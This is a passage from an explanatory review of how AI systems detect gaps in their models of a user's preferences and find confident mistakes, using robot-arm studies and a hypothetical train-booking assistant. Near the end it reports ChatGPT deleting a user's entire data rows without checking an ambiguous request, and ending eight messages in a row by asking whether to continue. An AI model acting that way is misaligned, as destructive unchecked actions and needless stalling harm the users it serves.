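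Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model contained three considerations: efficient movement, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. When participants were asked to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot identified the right consideration with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations.

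The researchers then asked the participants to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a preference the model did not include. The method detected this gap. The robot's belief spread over all its hypotheses, and the lowest values of β were the most probable. Combining all 12 demonstrations strengthened this result.

The same instruction gave mixed results from a different starting position. Some participants chose a path that also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. Others took the shortest path around their body, regardless of the laptop, and the robot's confidence stayed low. With all 12 demonstrations combined, the robot still slightly favoured the laptop as the explanation, but with less confidence than in the true laptop task.

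The method can also detect a gap that isn't there. In another task, participants had to keep the cup close to the table, a consideration the model already included. The model's ideal movement lowered the cup immediately, but most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration seemed to fit the model poorly. With all 12 demonstrations, the robot identified the right consideration.

Full demonstrations are laborious, so the researchers adapted the method to *corrections*, in which someone pushes the arm while it moves. The robot works out how the push changed each consideration in its model, and then calculates the smallest push that would have had the same effect:

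β = *k* / (2λ × (size of the actual push² − size of the smallest push²))

Here *k* is the number of directions in which the arm can be pushed, and λ is the penalty on the person's effort. A push straight down lowers the cup towards the table efficiently, so β is high. If someone mostly twists the cup and lowers it only slightly, β is low, and the change in height was probably an accident.

The robot turns β into a probability *p* that its model explains the push, and adjusts each weight accordingly:

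new weight = old weight − α × *p* × (change in the consideration)

α determines how fast the robot learns in general. With *p* = 1 this is the standard learning rule, and with *p* = 0 the robot ignores the push. To relate β to *p*, the researchers first had to collect pushes from 12 more people whose intentions they knew. A personal assistant would need something similar, namely past choices for which someone has established whether the model covered the reason.

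A user study with another 12 participants compared this rule with the standard one. The robot carried the cup either too high or at the wrong angle, and in half the tasks its model lacked the aspect that participants had to correct. In those tasks, the confidence estimate brought the robot significantly closer to the desired behaviour, while in the others the two rules did equally well. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the confidence estimate, but did not feel that the robot understood them or completed the task better. This is plausible, because a robot that ignores a push about the cup's angle avoids learning something false about the table, but its model still lacks the angle.

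Ana's assistant shouldn't ignore what it can't explain, because it would then keep its old model and discard the evidence against it. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with a person could instead stop and ask for clarification. Zurek and colleagues' robot asks for demonstrations of the unknown task and adds that task to its list. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) have the robot request data that specifically teach it the missing consideration.

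### What a poor fit does not reveal

The alarm does not identify the gap. In Ana's case, β = 0 would be just as probable if she were avoiding a particular station or following her employer's travel rules. Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues point out in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that a robot may also already have the right consideration but measure it badly in a new setting. Earlier detectors treated this as a missing consideration, so the robot would learn a new one every time. As its list of considerations grew, so would the risk of learning from chance correlations.

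A more basic problem is that β = 0 literally means that Ana chooses at random. The calculation can't distinguish a fickle person from an incomplete model, because in both cases the scores fail to predict the choices. Bobu and colleagues consider the reverse mistake the biggest limitation of their method. A gap in the model can look like slight noise when a wrong hypothesis fits the input fairly well, and the more a model can express, the more likely it is that some hypothesis will fit. They expect that only plentiful and varied input will solve this, because no single hypothesis would then explain all of it. The problem matters for assistants based on language models, which can write a plausible profile to match almost any handful of choices.

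Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, offer a way to narrow the question down. They compare a model with a lookup table that records the average answer for every combination of the known considerations. Given enough data, no model that uses the same considerations can predict better than the table. They define

completeness = (error of a naive guess − error of the model) / (error of a naive guess − error of the table)

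The leading theory of how people value gambles was 95% complete, so only new factors could improve its predictions much. The best model tested of how people perceive randomness was only 24% complete, so its predictions could improve a lot through better use of the same factors.

For Ana's assistant, the table would have one entry for the question about the fast train, since price and travel time are the same in the evening and in the daytime. If the assistant asked equally often at both times, that entry would show her taking the fast train 48% of the time. No model using only price and travel time could predict her choice much better than a coin toss, so the assistant would know that either it needs a new consideration or Ana really is erratic. Even this would take many answers to the same question, which economists can collect from a crowd but a single user will rarely provide.

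A third possible explanation for a poor fit is that Ana has exactly the preferences in the model but makes mistakes of a kind that the Bradley-Terry rule doesn't describe. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell this apart from a missing consideration. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), which summarises the theoretical work, it is in general impossible to infer both someone's preferences and their pattern of errors from behaviour. In some settings, even a tiny mistake about the errors can lead to almost arbitrarily large mistakes about the preferences.

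Similar limits apply to the feedback that companies use to train chatbots. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the data, such as the day of the week. Its model predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single score, then calculates how much of the total variation in scores comes from differences between the responses. A low share suggests hidden context.

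The test data were judgements from raters, some of whom had been asked to prefer helpful and honest answers, and others to prefer answers that did not go along with harmful requests. The data did not record which instruction applied, but the method still detected a hidden context. It did not identify the missing instruction, and the definition of hidden context includes ordinary human inconsistency, so a wide range of scores can also result from noise.

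### What people keep constant

A low β indicates that the behaviour as a whole is hard to explain. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) looks at each consideration separately. In its example, a person shows a robot how to carry coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes the laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can't tell whether the laptop is unimportant or the person was too busy with the cup to attend to it.

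They therefore give every consideration *i* its own β, which represents how much attention the person paid to it:

P(movement | θ, β) is proportional to e^(sum over all *i* of β*ᵢ* × θ*ᵢ* × φ*ᵢ*)

φ*ᵢ* is the value of the consideration for this movement, such as the distance to the laptop, and θ*ᵢ* is its true weight. If β*ᵢ* is zero, the product is zero whatever the weight, so the demonstrations contain no information about θ*ᵢ*. A standard learning method would conclude that the weight is low.

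The researchers look for neglected considerations by measuring how much each one varies between demonstrations. If a person passes the laptop at distances of 29, 30 and 31 centimetres, the variance is 1. If the distances are 10, 28 and 45 centimetres, the variance is 306, which suggests that the person was not controlling the distance. What counts as a high variance differs between considerations, so the researchers simulate demonstrators who attend to different things and record each consideration's typical variance when it is attended to and when it is neglected. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer which set of neglected considerations best explains the observed variances.

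This requires a short starting list of considerations, because four can form 16 sets but 20 can form more than a million. The researchers therefore have a language model, GPT-5.2, remove those that are irrelevant to the task. They ask it what a "typical human" would consider necessary and tell it to reject anything doubtful. That is sensible for a robot with a full cup, but a personal assistant needs to find the considerations that matter to its user and not to most people. The filter might well keep Ana's dislike of late arrivals, but it would remove a more unusual preference.

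The robot then names the neglected consideration and asks for more demonstrations. For example, it might tell the person that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop. It treats the new demonstrations as evidence mainly about that consideration, and the original ones as evidence about the other considerations. The robot has to ask because a high variance can also mean that the person doesn't care about the consideration.

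In the simulated tests, a demonstrator with four relevant considerations ignored one or two of them in ten demonstrations, and then gave up to five more. The robot recovered the true preferences faster when it asked about the considerations it had detected than when it asked about random ones, and did almost as well as a version that was given the right answer. This held when the researchers added four irrelevant objects, which the language model filtered out. The size of the advantage varied. When the neglected consideration was the height above the table, the robot did well from the start, because movements that satisfied the other three considerations tended to be low anyway.

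### Does naming the gap help people?

Merker and colleagues then had 12 participants teach a real robot arm to carry a mug. Each participant gave demonstrations in three conditions. The robot either asked for a demonstration without comment, first showed how it would currently move, or named the consideration it was uncertain about. The researchers scored the robot's choice of movements from 0 (the worst available) to 1 (the best) and measured how much the new demonstrations changed that score. The score rose by 0.021 when the robot named the consideration, but fell by 0.018 when it made no comment and by 0.016 when it showed its movement.

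Most of this difference came from how the robot used the demonstrations. It gave extra weight to the named consideration, which was justified only if the participant had been told to focus on it. When the researchers left out this weighting, the demonstrations given after an explanation lowered the score by 0.017, about as much as the others did. When they applied the weighting in all three conditions, the remaining differences were not statistically significant. This suggests that a targeted question is useful to an assistant partly because the assistant knows what the answer is about.

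Participants who only saw the robot's movement often misjudged what it had failed to learn. Naming the consideration the robot was uncertain about caused a different misunderstanding. When told that it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some participants moved the mug as far away as possible, while others moved it closer to demonstrate a safe working distance. Naming the consideration did not reduce the workload. Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred seeing the robot's movement and two preferred no comment.

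The study did not test whether variance reveals what a real person has neglected. The robot always named the right consideration because the researchers had chosen it, and the initial demonstrations were the same for everyone.

### Questions about what was neglected

Asking for another demonstration gives more work to someone who has already had trouble showing what they want. A follow-up paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the extra demonstrations with simple choices in which the robot shows two movements and the person picks one. The method selects the pairs by expected information gain, but first repairs the belief used to calculate it.

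The repair starts from what the robot learned from the demonstrations, which is an estimate of each weight and a degree of certainty about it. The robot keeps both for any consideration that the person demonstrated well. For a neglected consideration, it discards both and treats every possible value of the weight as equally plausible. If the language model judged a consideration irrelevant, the robot assumes that its weight is close to zero. This assumption is stronger the more often the language model gave that verdict in ten separate queries.

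This addresses the false confidence that stopped Ana's assistant from asking useful questions. If the assistant learned that its estimate of the value of her time was unreliable and went back to even odds, questions about that value would score highly again. The robot's flat belief likewise makes questions about the neglected considerations score highest, without any change to the scoring rule.

With each question, the robot also tells the person which consideration it is uncertain about and asks them to focus on it when they compare the two movements. It then interprets the answer as a judgement about that consideration alone.

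The simulations covered 20 combinations of a scene (a utensil near a stove or a coffee cup near a laptop) and neglected considerations. Compared with a standard method that also asked the most informative question but kept the original belief, flattening the belief improved the result by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions, when the simulated person had neglected both the distance to a bystander and whether the utensil pointed at them. Setting only the irrelevant weights to near zero helped less, so much of the benefit came from discarding misleading conclusions about neglected considerations.

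If the robot wrongly flags a consideration that the person had demonstrated well, it discards correct knowledge and performs worse until the answers have replaced it. Ana's assistant would have the same problem if it reset an estimate every time her behaviour seemed odd.

In the simulations, when only one consideration had been neglected, the explanations helped at first, but performance later declined. The answers dealt only with that consideration, so the robot learned that distance to the bystander mattered, but not how much it mattered compared with everything else. As the robot gave distance more weight, it gave the other considerations less. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's focus again once the robot has learned enough about the neglected consideration, but they have not tested this.

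In the user study, 12 participants answered ten questions in each of two tasks, under four conditions: with and without the flattened belief, and with and without explanations. Flattening the belief and adding explanations each significantly improved what the robot learned, and were about equally effective alone. Together, they improved it by more than the sum of their separate gains. There was still a benefit after ten questions, despite the decline seen in the simulations.

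Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer. Average workload, on a scale from 0 to 100, was about 17 with explanations and 25 without. Participants did not significantly prefer any of the four conditions, and some disliked concentrating on one consideration because they wanted to balance them all. Participants in this study reported far less physical effort than those who had guided the arm by hand in the earlier study (3.8 against 31.7), but overall workload did not differ significantly.

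These results show how much a correct diagnosis helps. The researchers gave the system the true list of neglected considerations, and the faulty demonstrations came from a simulated teacher that ignored one consideration completely. The researchers also told participants which four goals to pursue. The study therefore doesn't show how often the robot would find the right gap in a real person's demonstrations, or how well the method would recover people's own preferences.

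### When two considerations coincide

Neither method would have detected the gap from Ana's original refusals, when all the cheap trains on her route arrived after 22:00. If the assistant again starts with even odds that β is 0 or 0.1, the probability of β = 0 falls to 26% after three refusals of a cheap late train and to 6% after six. The hypothesis that an hour is worth €30 fits these choices well, so the assistant becomes more confident in a model that has no term for arrival time.

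Variance doesn't help either. The assistant calculates the variance of arrival time only if arrival time is on its list. Even then, it finds that Ana's chosen trains are all fast and all arrive before ten. Since speed and arrival time both vary little, she seems to attend to both, and the assistant has no reason to ask which one matters. Arrival times would also vary little if the timetable offered hardly any choice. Merker and colleagues assume that the variances of different considerations are independent, but acknowledge that considerations are often correlated in practice.

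*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) studied such a coincidence. A robot had to learn to avoid a laptop that stood next to a cup. Moving the arm away from the laptop also moved it away from the cup, and none of the four models tested learned from these corrections that only the laptop mattered. The researchers then kept the robot's movement the same and moved the laptop instead. Only the change in the laptop's position could then explain the correction, and one of the four models learned the right preference.

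The successful model had built-in measurements of the arm's position relative to each object. The other three still failed, so separating the two objects was necessary but not sufficient. The researchers made all the corrections themselves and have not yet tested how other people would use the method. Ana's assistant could do the equivalent of moving the laptop by changing only the arrival time while keeping price and travel time the same.

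## Which test decisions expose confident mistakes?

Changing only the arrival time works if someone already suspects that arrival times matter. Ana's assistant doesn't, and it could vary many other things in a timetable, such as the number of changes, the station or the day of the week. Instead, it can predict her choice in many different situations, ask her to choose, and see where its predictions fail. Ana might answer 20 of these *test decisions* before she loses patience, so the assistant has to select them carefully.

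### Borderline cases and confident predictions

Suppose the assistant has asked Ana mostly about daytime journeys and is now almost certain, correctly, that she values an hour at €10. It considers two offers in which the fast train saves two hours and twelve minutes. If the fast train costs €22 more than the slow one, the model predicts a 50/50 choice. If it costs €44 more, the model predicts with 90% confidence that Ana will take the slow train.

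The €22 offer is a borderline case. Active learning usually selects such cases because they help estimate a number, like the value of an hour. But neither answer would contradict the model, because it doesn't predict one train over the other. Ana's answer to the €44 offer could show that the model is wrong.

Suppose the assistant has not thought of a better account of Ana's preferences. Each of her answers shifts the odds between that account and the assistant's model by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the answer. The better account can't give an answer more than 100%, so an answer to which the assistant's model gave 50% favours the better account by a factor of two at most, while an answer to which it gave 10% can favour it by a factor of ten. Three of these 10% answers can shift the odds by a factor of 1,000. To have the same effect, Ana would have to answer ten 50% questions,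 all the way the better account predicts.

The drawback of testing confident predictions is that most of them are right. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) models how individual users compare transplant cases. A simple linear model of each user was very accurate when it put one option clearly ahead. One of the methods tested therefore uses the linear model for those cases and passes only the close ones to a language model, which also reads the user's explanations. The language model is told to override the linear model if an explanation points to an exception. But the language model never receives the clear-cut cases, so it can't correct the linear model's confident mistakes.

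An assistant without a numerical model can still state how confident it is. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) gives a language model examples of one user's choices between screen designs, then asks it to predict the next choice with a confidence between 0 and 1. That number may be very inaccurate, but a search for confident mistakes can start from it and will show where it is wrong.

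### Groups of similar cases

Researchers first developed such searches for classifiers. Lakkaraju and colleagues assumed that an engineer has a finished classifier, cannot look inside it, and has many cases without correct labels. A person can supply the correct label for a limited number of them. The search covers only cases that the classifier assigned, with more than 65% confidence, to a class where false alarms are harmful. For a personal assistant, the equivalent would be purchases it is about to make without asking.

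The method relies on confident mistakes occurring in clusters. If the classifier mistook one white dog for a cat, it has probably mistaken others too. An algorithm therefore sorts the cases into groups with similar features and similar confidence, and favours groups that a short description can cover.

A second algorithm decides which group to test next. It faces the same problem as a gambler with several slot machines, who has to balance playing the best machine so far against trying the others. This is known as a *multi-armed bandit* problem. The algorithm tests one case from each group, and from then on always picks the group with the highest value of

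average reward so far + bonus for uncertainty

The reward for testing a case is

(1 if it is a confident mistake, otherwise 0) − γ × (cost of asking)

γ sets how much the cost counts, and was 0.2 in the experiments. For text, the cost increased with length, because longer passages take more time to judge. The bonus is larger for groups that the algorithm has rarely tested, so it returns to them occasionally. It also gives less weight to old results as a group shrinks, since the remaining cases may contain fewer mistakes.

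Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, subjective and objective sentences, Amazon reviews, and photos of cats and dogs. They let it check 20% of the confident predictions. On the photos, it did better than choosing cases at random, those with the lowest confidence, or those least like the training data. It soon checked fewer white cats, which were in the training data, and kept returning to brown dogs, which were not.

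These results probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers created most of the blind spots by removing whole groups of examples from the training data, which made the mistakes likely to cluster. Nobody has shown that mistakes about a person's preferences cluster as neatly.

The method also requires that the data contain something that distinguishes the mistakes from correct predictions, even if the classifier ignores it. Otherwise, no search can do better than chance. The assistant can use Ana's arrival times, since it can sort journeys by them without assuming that they matter, but it can't use the unlit path near her flat, which is not in its data.

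### Finding different mistakes

The bandit algorithm gets the same reward for finding the tenth white dog as for the first. In *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, Bansal and Weld (2018) trained a classifier on photos that included no black cats and looked at the first five mistakes that the best strategy under this reward would find. Most were striped tabbies near a cage, so an engineer would keep seeing the same blind spot and miss the others.

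Bansal and Weld therefore score the whole set of discovered mistakes:

score = sum over all cases of (confidence in the case × its similarity to the nearest mistake found)

A mistake close to an earlier one adds little to this score, while a mistake in an unexplored area adds a lot. At each step, Bansal and Weld's algorithm estimates how likely each case is to be a mistake and how much it would add to the score, then tests the case where the product of the two is highest. On four datasets, it scored between 24% and 46% higher than the bandit algorithm. On average, it reached 60.9% of the score of a similar search that was given the location of every mistake in advance. Bansal and Weld note that their algorithm's advantage over the bandit algorithm is not surprising, because the bandit algorithm was designed for a different goal.

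The new score also gives more weight to mistakes in situations that occur often. This is useful for describing a classifier's weaknesses but less suitable for a personal assistant. Ana's sister meets her at the station only twice a year, so this exception would add almost nothing to the score. But a rare mistake can be expensive if it involves a non-refundable ticket, so an assistant would also need to consider the possible damage.

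### Mistakes that a good model should make

If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 predictions, about ten should be wrong. If exactly ten are wrong, the model is well *calibrated*, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, object that the earlier searches count these ten errors as discoveries, although they reveal nothing that the confidence had not already indicated. What matters is whether mistakes are more frequent than they should be. Maurer and Bennette measure this with the *standardized discovery ratio*:

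ratio = mistakes found / sum of (1 − confidence) over all cases tested

The ratio is the number of actual mistakes divided by the number expected. If 10 of the 100 predictions are expected to be wrong, 10 mistakes give a ratio of 1. Thirty mistakes give a ratio of 3, which would indicate a blind spot or general overconfidence.

Maurer and Bennette also found a problem with the coverage score. They drew 1,000 random samples from each of Bansal and Weld's datasets and allowed 100 tests per sample. Testing the least confident predictions gave a higher coverage score than the search designed to maximize it. Bansal and Weld had found the reverse, so the ranking seems to depend on details of the experiment. Maurer and Bennette attribute their result to the score counting the classifier's confidence in the cases around a mistake but not in the mistake itself. A search can therefore score well by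 finding many mistakes that the classifier was fairly unsure about.

Their own search gives each mistake a reward of

log(1 / (1 − confidence))

With natural logarithms, this is about 1.0 for a mistake made with 65% confidence and 4.6 for one made with 99%. The search also loses points if the mistakes it has found are far from the remaining cases, which favors searches that spread out.

On two of the four datasets, all the methods had similar discovery ratios. The classifier was most overconfident just above the 65% threshold on those datasets, so even a search through the least certain predictions found the problem. On the other two, the classifier was overconfident in its higher-confidence predictions, and the new search typically did best. For the photos, its median ratio was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of the bandit algorithm. An assistant can't know in advance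 where it is overconfident, so it should test predictions at several levels of confidence.

### Asking people to break a rule

These algorithms can only test cases already in a collection, but people can make up new ones. Maurer and Bennette describe an early attempt, a game called *Beat the Machine*, in which players earned money for finding websites that fooled a hate-speech classifier. The players had to work out for themselves where to look.

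In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) gave online workers more help by showing them a short rule and a text to which it applied. An algorithm had produced the rules to approximate the classifier's confident predictions. One rule might be that a film review is positive if it contains the word "best" but not the word "bad". If the classifier had misjudged the text, workers reported the mistake. If not, they tried to rewrite the text so that its meaning changed but the rule still applied, for example as "The best part was leaving the cinema."

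The researchers subtracted the cost of the workers' time from the number of mistakes found. By this measure, the method did 67.5% better than the bandit algorithm on film reviews, 32.1% better on food reviews and 68.5% better on text messages. Seeing the rules helped workers a lot, except with the film reviews, where the rules poorly described what the classifier did. Choosing the next rule at random worked about as well as choosing it with a bandit algorithm.

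Ana's assistant could show her a rule such as "You take the slow train unless the fast one costs less than €10 for each hour it saves" and ask when this would be wrong. She might then mention late arrivals, even if the timetable did not list them. This method depends on Ana having noticed the preference herself and on the rule accurately describing the assistant's behaviour. An assistant that runs on a language model could easily write a plausible summary of Ana's preferences that doesn't match its own predictions.

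A language model can also help find other mistakes from a known one. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) gave people or GPT-3.5 examples of a classifier's confident mistakes. For each mistake, the people or GPT-3.5 suggested a possible explanation and a different weakness that the classifier might also have, then wrote new examples to match. Retraining the classifier on these examples reduced the number of confident mistakes by 22.4% on average with GPT-3.5 and by 15.8% with people, although people did better on some of the more familiar tasks.

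The same approach could yield new test decisions for Ana. If the assistant finds that she avoids arriving late, a language model might generate the guess that she also dislikes leaving before dawn. A single test decision could provide the first evidence for or against that guess.

### Twenty test decisions for Ana

Ana's assistant can pick 20 pairs of trains from the timetable where the slow train costs about €44 less and takes about two hours and twelve minutes longer. For each pair, it predicts with 90% confidence that she will take the slow train. It records the prediction without showing it to her, so that it doesn't influence her choice.

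The assistant then sorts the pairs into four groups by the arrival time of the slow train. In the last group, the slow train arrives after 22:00 and the fast one before. The assistant tests two pairs from each group. Suppose it is wrong about both of the late trains and one of the morning trains. It uses most of the remaining 12 test decisions on these two groups, and ends up with the following results:

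| Slow train arrives | Test decisions | Mistakes expected | Mistakes found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 12:00 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 12:00 to 18:00 | 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 18:00 to 22:00 | 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| After 22:00 | 9 | 0.9 | 8 | 8.9 |

The ratio of 2.0 for the morning trains is weak evidence of a blind spot, because even if the assistant's confidence were exactly right, it would make at least one mistake in five such predictions 41% of the time. Eight or more mistakes in nine predictions would occur by chance less than once in ten million times, so the assistant has found a blind spot there. It can't yet tell whether Ana minds the late hour itself or, for instance, missing the last bus.

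A photo of a dog always shows a dog, but Ana is not perfectly consistent. One unexpected answer may be a slip, so the assistant needs several unexpected answers from the same group before it draws a conclusion.

The assistant didn't need nine test decisions about late trains. Three mistakes in the first three would already have had only a one-in-a-thousand probability of happening by chance. Following Bansal and Weld, the assistant could have used the other six to look for a different blind spot, for instance by sorting the journeys by the number of changes. It would have to avoid sorting them in too many ways. With 100 separate groups of three test decisions each, there is a nearly 10% chance that at least one group consists entirely of mistakes by coincidence.

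Random testing would have been less effective. If late trains make up 5% of the pairs, a random selection of 20 would contain none 36% of the time. The assistant's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem either, since it would be about 86% instead of the expected 90%. Because the assistant looked for cases where it might fail, the nine mistakes in the table do not mean that it is wrong about nearly half of Ana's journeys.

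### Questions and edge cases from a language model

A timetable provides a list of test decisions, but most of what a personal agent does, such as declining an invitation or answering a complaint, has no such list. A language model can invent cases instead. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) call their approach *generative active task elicitation*, or GATE. They had GPT-4 question people for five minutes and then predict those people's judgements.

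The study covered three topics: which online articles people would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. The last of these is partly a matter of knowledge, but it involves many rules and exceptions. GPT-4 used one of three forms of question with each participant:

| Form | Example | Participants (articles / bread / email) |
|---|---|---|
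| Edge cases | Is it ethical to steal bread if you are starving and it would otherwise go to waste? | 30 / 30 / 20 |
| Yes-or-no questions | Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness? | 31 / 30 / 19 |
| Open questions | What hobbies do you enjoy in your free time, and why? | 31 / 31 / 19 |

For comparison, another 86 people spent up to five minutes describing their preferences in writing. Two more groups, of 30 and 31 people, rated existing news articles that were either picked at random or selected to cover a range of subjects. There were 388 participants in total.

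Afterwards, each participant judged 16 new articles, 28 new situations involving stolen bread or 54 new email addresses. GPT-4 used what each person had said earlier to estimate the probability that they would answer yes to each case. The researchers scored it by the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. If it gave yes a probability of 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. The main measure was how much this score improved over the five minutes compared with asking nothing, with early improvements counting for more.

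For articles, open questions did best against the existing methods, leading to significantly better predictions than written descriptions or either way of rating articles. For email addresses, open questions also did better than written descriptions, but only edge cases gave a significant improvement over asking nothing. This fits the idea that edge cases are most useful where there are many exceptions. For the bread scenarios, all three forms were significantly better than asking nothing, but none was significantly better than a written description. The study therefore does not establish which form is best for moral questions.

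GATE's advantage was mainly speed. After the full five minutes, its predictions were generally still better, but the differences were often not significant. Li and colleagues conclude that it learns quickly and then levels off, so a longer interview may not be worthwhile. The improvements were smaller, particularly for open questions, on another measure that checks whether the model gives higher probabilities to the cases that people accept.

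Participants generally found answering questions less mentally demanding than writing a description, especially if they only had to judge edge cases or answer yes or no. They also said the chatbot raised aspects they had not considered, more so for bread and email addresses than for articles.

The test cases also changed how people saw their own descriptions. Those who had written about their reading preferences rated how well they had covered the important points at 5.3 out of 7 on average, then lowered this to 3.9 after seeing the actual articles. For the bread scenarios, the average fell from 5.4 to 4.8. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". That single example showed that an assistant relying on the written rule would have been confidently wrong.

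### Do these edge cases find confident mistakes?

GATE was not designed to search for confident mistakes. The instructions for edge cases told GPT-4 to come up with the most informative case and to cover aspects it had not asked about before, but did not tell it to predict the answer first. The questions therefore covered a range of topics, much as Bansal and Weld recommend, but any confident mistake they exposed was found by chance. The scores average over all test cases, so they do not show whether the remaining mistakes were confident.

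An assistant could add the missing step by generating many cases, predicting Ana's answer to each, and asking her mainly about those where it is confident. The language model would supply considerations that the assistant's model of Ana lacks, and the assistant could use its recorded predictions to find out which of them matter. Li and colleagues did not test this combination.

When the researchers replaced GPT-4 with the open model Mixtral, the predictions were about as good, but Mixtral tended to keep asking about one topic. One participant mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction, and Mixtral asked about little else. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked about articles on how running could help people prepare for real-world emergencies. An interview like this can leave large areas untested even if each question seems reasonable.

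The researchers also had the newer GPT-4o make predictions from the original conversations. Open questions were still significantly better than the existing methods for articles, but the results for email addresses were weaker. GPT-4o was more easily misled by careless answers than GPT-4. One participant said that an address did not need a period after the @ sign. GPT-4o concluded that this person would reject "user@domain.edu", but they accepted it, as GPT-4 had predicted. Test decisions are one way to catch such mistakes.

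Later work has trained language models to ask better questions. *TO-GATE* (2025) penalises ineffective questions during training and adds a second component that summarises the answers. It achieved better results than earlier systems, but language models played the users and GPT-4 generated the conversations. The paper acknowledges that real people may respond differently. Li and colleagues had compared simulated users with real people. The simulations predicted well which methods would work with people for articles and email addresses, but not for the moral questions. The results with people come from models that are long outdated. Current models can probably write better questions, but this does not settle whether open questions or edge cases would now work best.

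An assistant can find edge cases more systematically by deriving them from rules. *EDGEGEN* (2026), a system for testing and training AI agents, extracts the rules from an agent's instructions, lists their possible combinations and creates a realistic scenario for each. Once Ana's assistant knows some of her rules, it could use this method to find exceptions. For example, it could ask about a late train that saves her €100, or one that arrives when her sister is at the station. But if nobody has told it about late arrivals, no combination of its rules will include them.

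Generated cases also need checking. In a small human review of test runs that *EDGEGEN* had marked as successful, only six out of ten airline tasks and four out of ten tasks from another benchmark were correct. In the others, the task lacked necessary details, the success criteria were wrong or the automatic judge had made a mistake. Having Ana judge the cases avoids the automatic judge's mistakes but not the other problems. If a test decision leaves out the arrival time, she may assume an afternoon train, and the assistant will misinterpret her answer.

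### Learning from how users react

All these methods take up some of the principal's time. Another option is to look for mistakes in past conversations. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with ChatGPT. Language models search the conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse, such as frustration or discouragement, then check whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change. Finally, they group the problems to find common patterns. Nobody has to specify in advance what kind of mistake to look for. OpenAI only uses conversations from users whose settings allow it.

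Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one example, a user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete certain data. Without checking what the user meant, ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows. The mistake became apparent only when the user ran the code and complained that all the data were gone. In another, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row by asking whether it should continue, until the user told it to stop. The Excel example closely resembles the confident mistakes of a personal agent, which acts on an assumption and learns from the user's reaction that it was wrong.

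More capable models were better at this task. Sheahan compared three OpenAI models on conversations that human experts had assessed. GPT-5 was better than the older o3 and o1 at finding real problems without raising false alarms, and its estimates of how serious the problems were came closer to the experts' estimates. The models also found some problems that the users did not appear to have noticed.

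The method is well suited to finding mistakes that affect many users, but it is much less useful for finding mistakes about one person. Suppose 4% of ordinary conversations contain a violation, and the rate doubles when the mood gets worse. Then 92% of the conversations in which the mood gets worse would still contain none. Ana may be irritable because of a bad day at work. Such coincidences matter less across millions of conversations, where real problems form patterns, but Ana may complain about a train only once or twice a year.

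The standard of comparison is different too. Booking a train that arrives at 23:30 is a mistake only because of Ana's preferences. It breaks no general rule, and many users would be happy with it. A search based on users' reactions could find the mistake if she complained, but if she put up with the late arrival silently, the conversation would contain no reaction to find.

When she does complain, the assistant can use the complaint to choose its next test decisions. It could vary the arrival time, the price and the number of changes in the booking that annoyed her, one at a time, and ask which versions she would have accepted.

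## How can a system add a consideration it did not have?

The test decisions have shown Ana's assistant that it misjudges trains arriving after 22:00. It can't use this yet, because its model scores journeys only by price and travel time. It has to express the new consideration in a form it can calculate with, check that the addition makes sense and give it a starting weight. Finally, it has to go back over Ana's earlier choices, which may now mean something different, and this is the only step that Bayes' rule handles.

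### Making room for a new hypothesis

*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives the example of a food inspector who orders five dishes in a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She expects 1% of dishes to be infected if the kitchen takes precautions and 20% if it doesn't. All five tests come out positive. The probability of that was one in ten billion with precautions and about one in 3,000 without them, so the odds are now more than three million to one that the kitchen is careless. But the result is so unlikely either way that the inspector thinks of a third possibility, that her test strips are contaminated and always come out positive. The five results she already has are enough to make this convincing. If she had given all three hypotheses the same probability at the start, the probability that the strips are contaminated would now be 99.97%.

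To add the third hypothesis, the inspector takes some probability from a *catch-all*, which stands for everything she has not thought of, and keeps the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities the same. Then she works out how probable the old evidence was under the new hypothesis. She gives the catch-all no number, because "none of the above" makes no predictions. Economists call the rule about ratios *reverse Bayesianism*. According to *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019), Karni and Vierø introduced it in 2013 for people who become aware of new possibilities.

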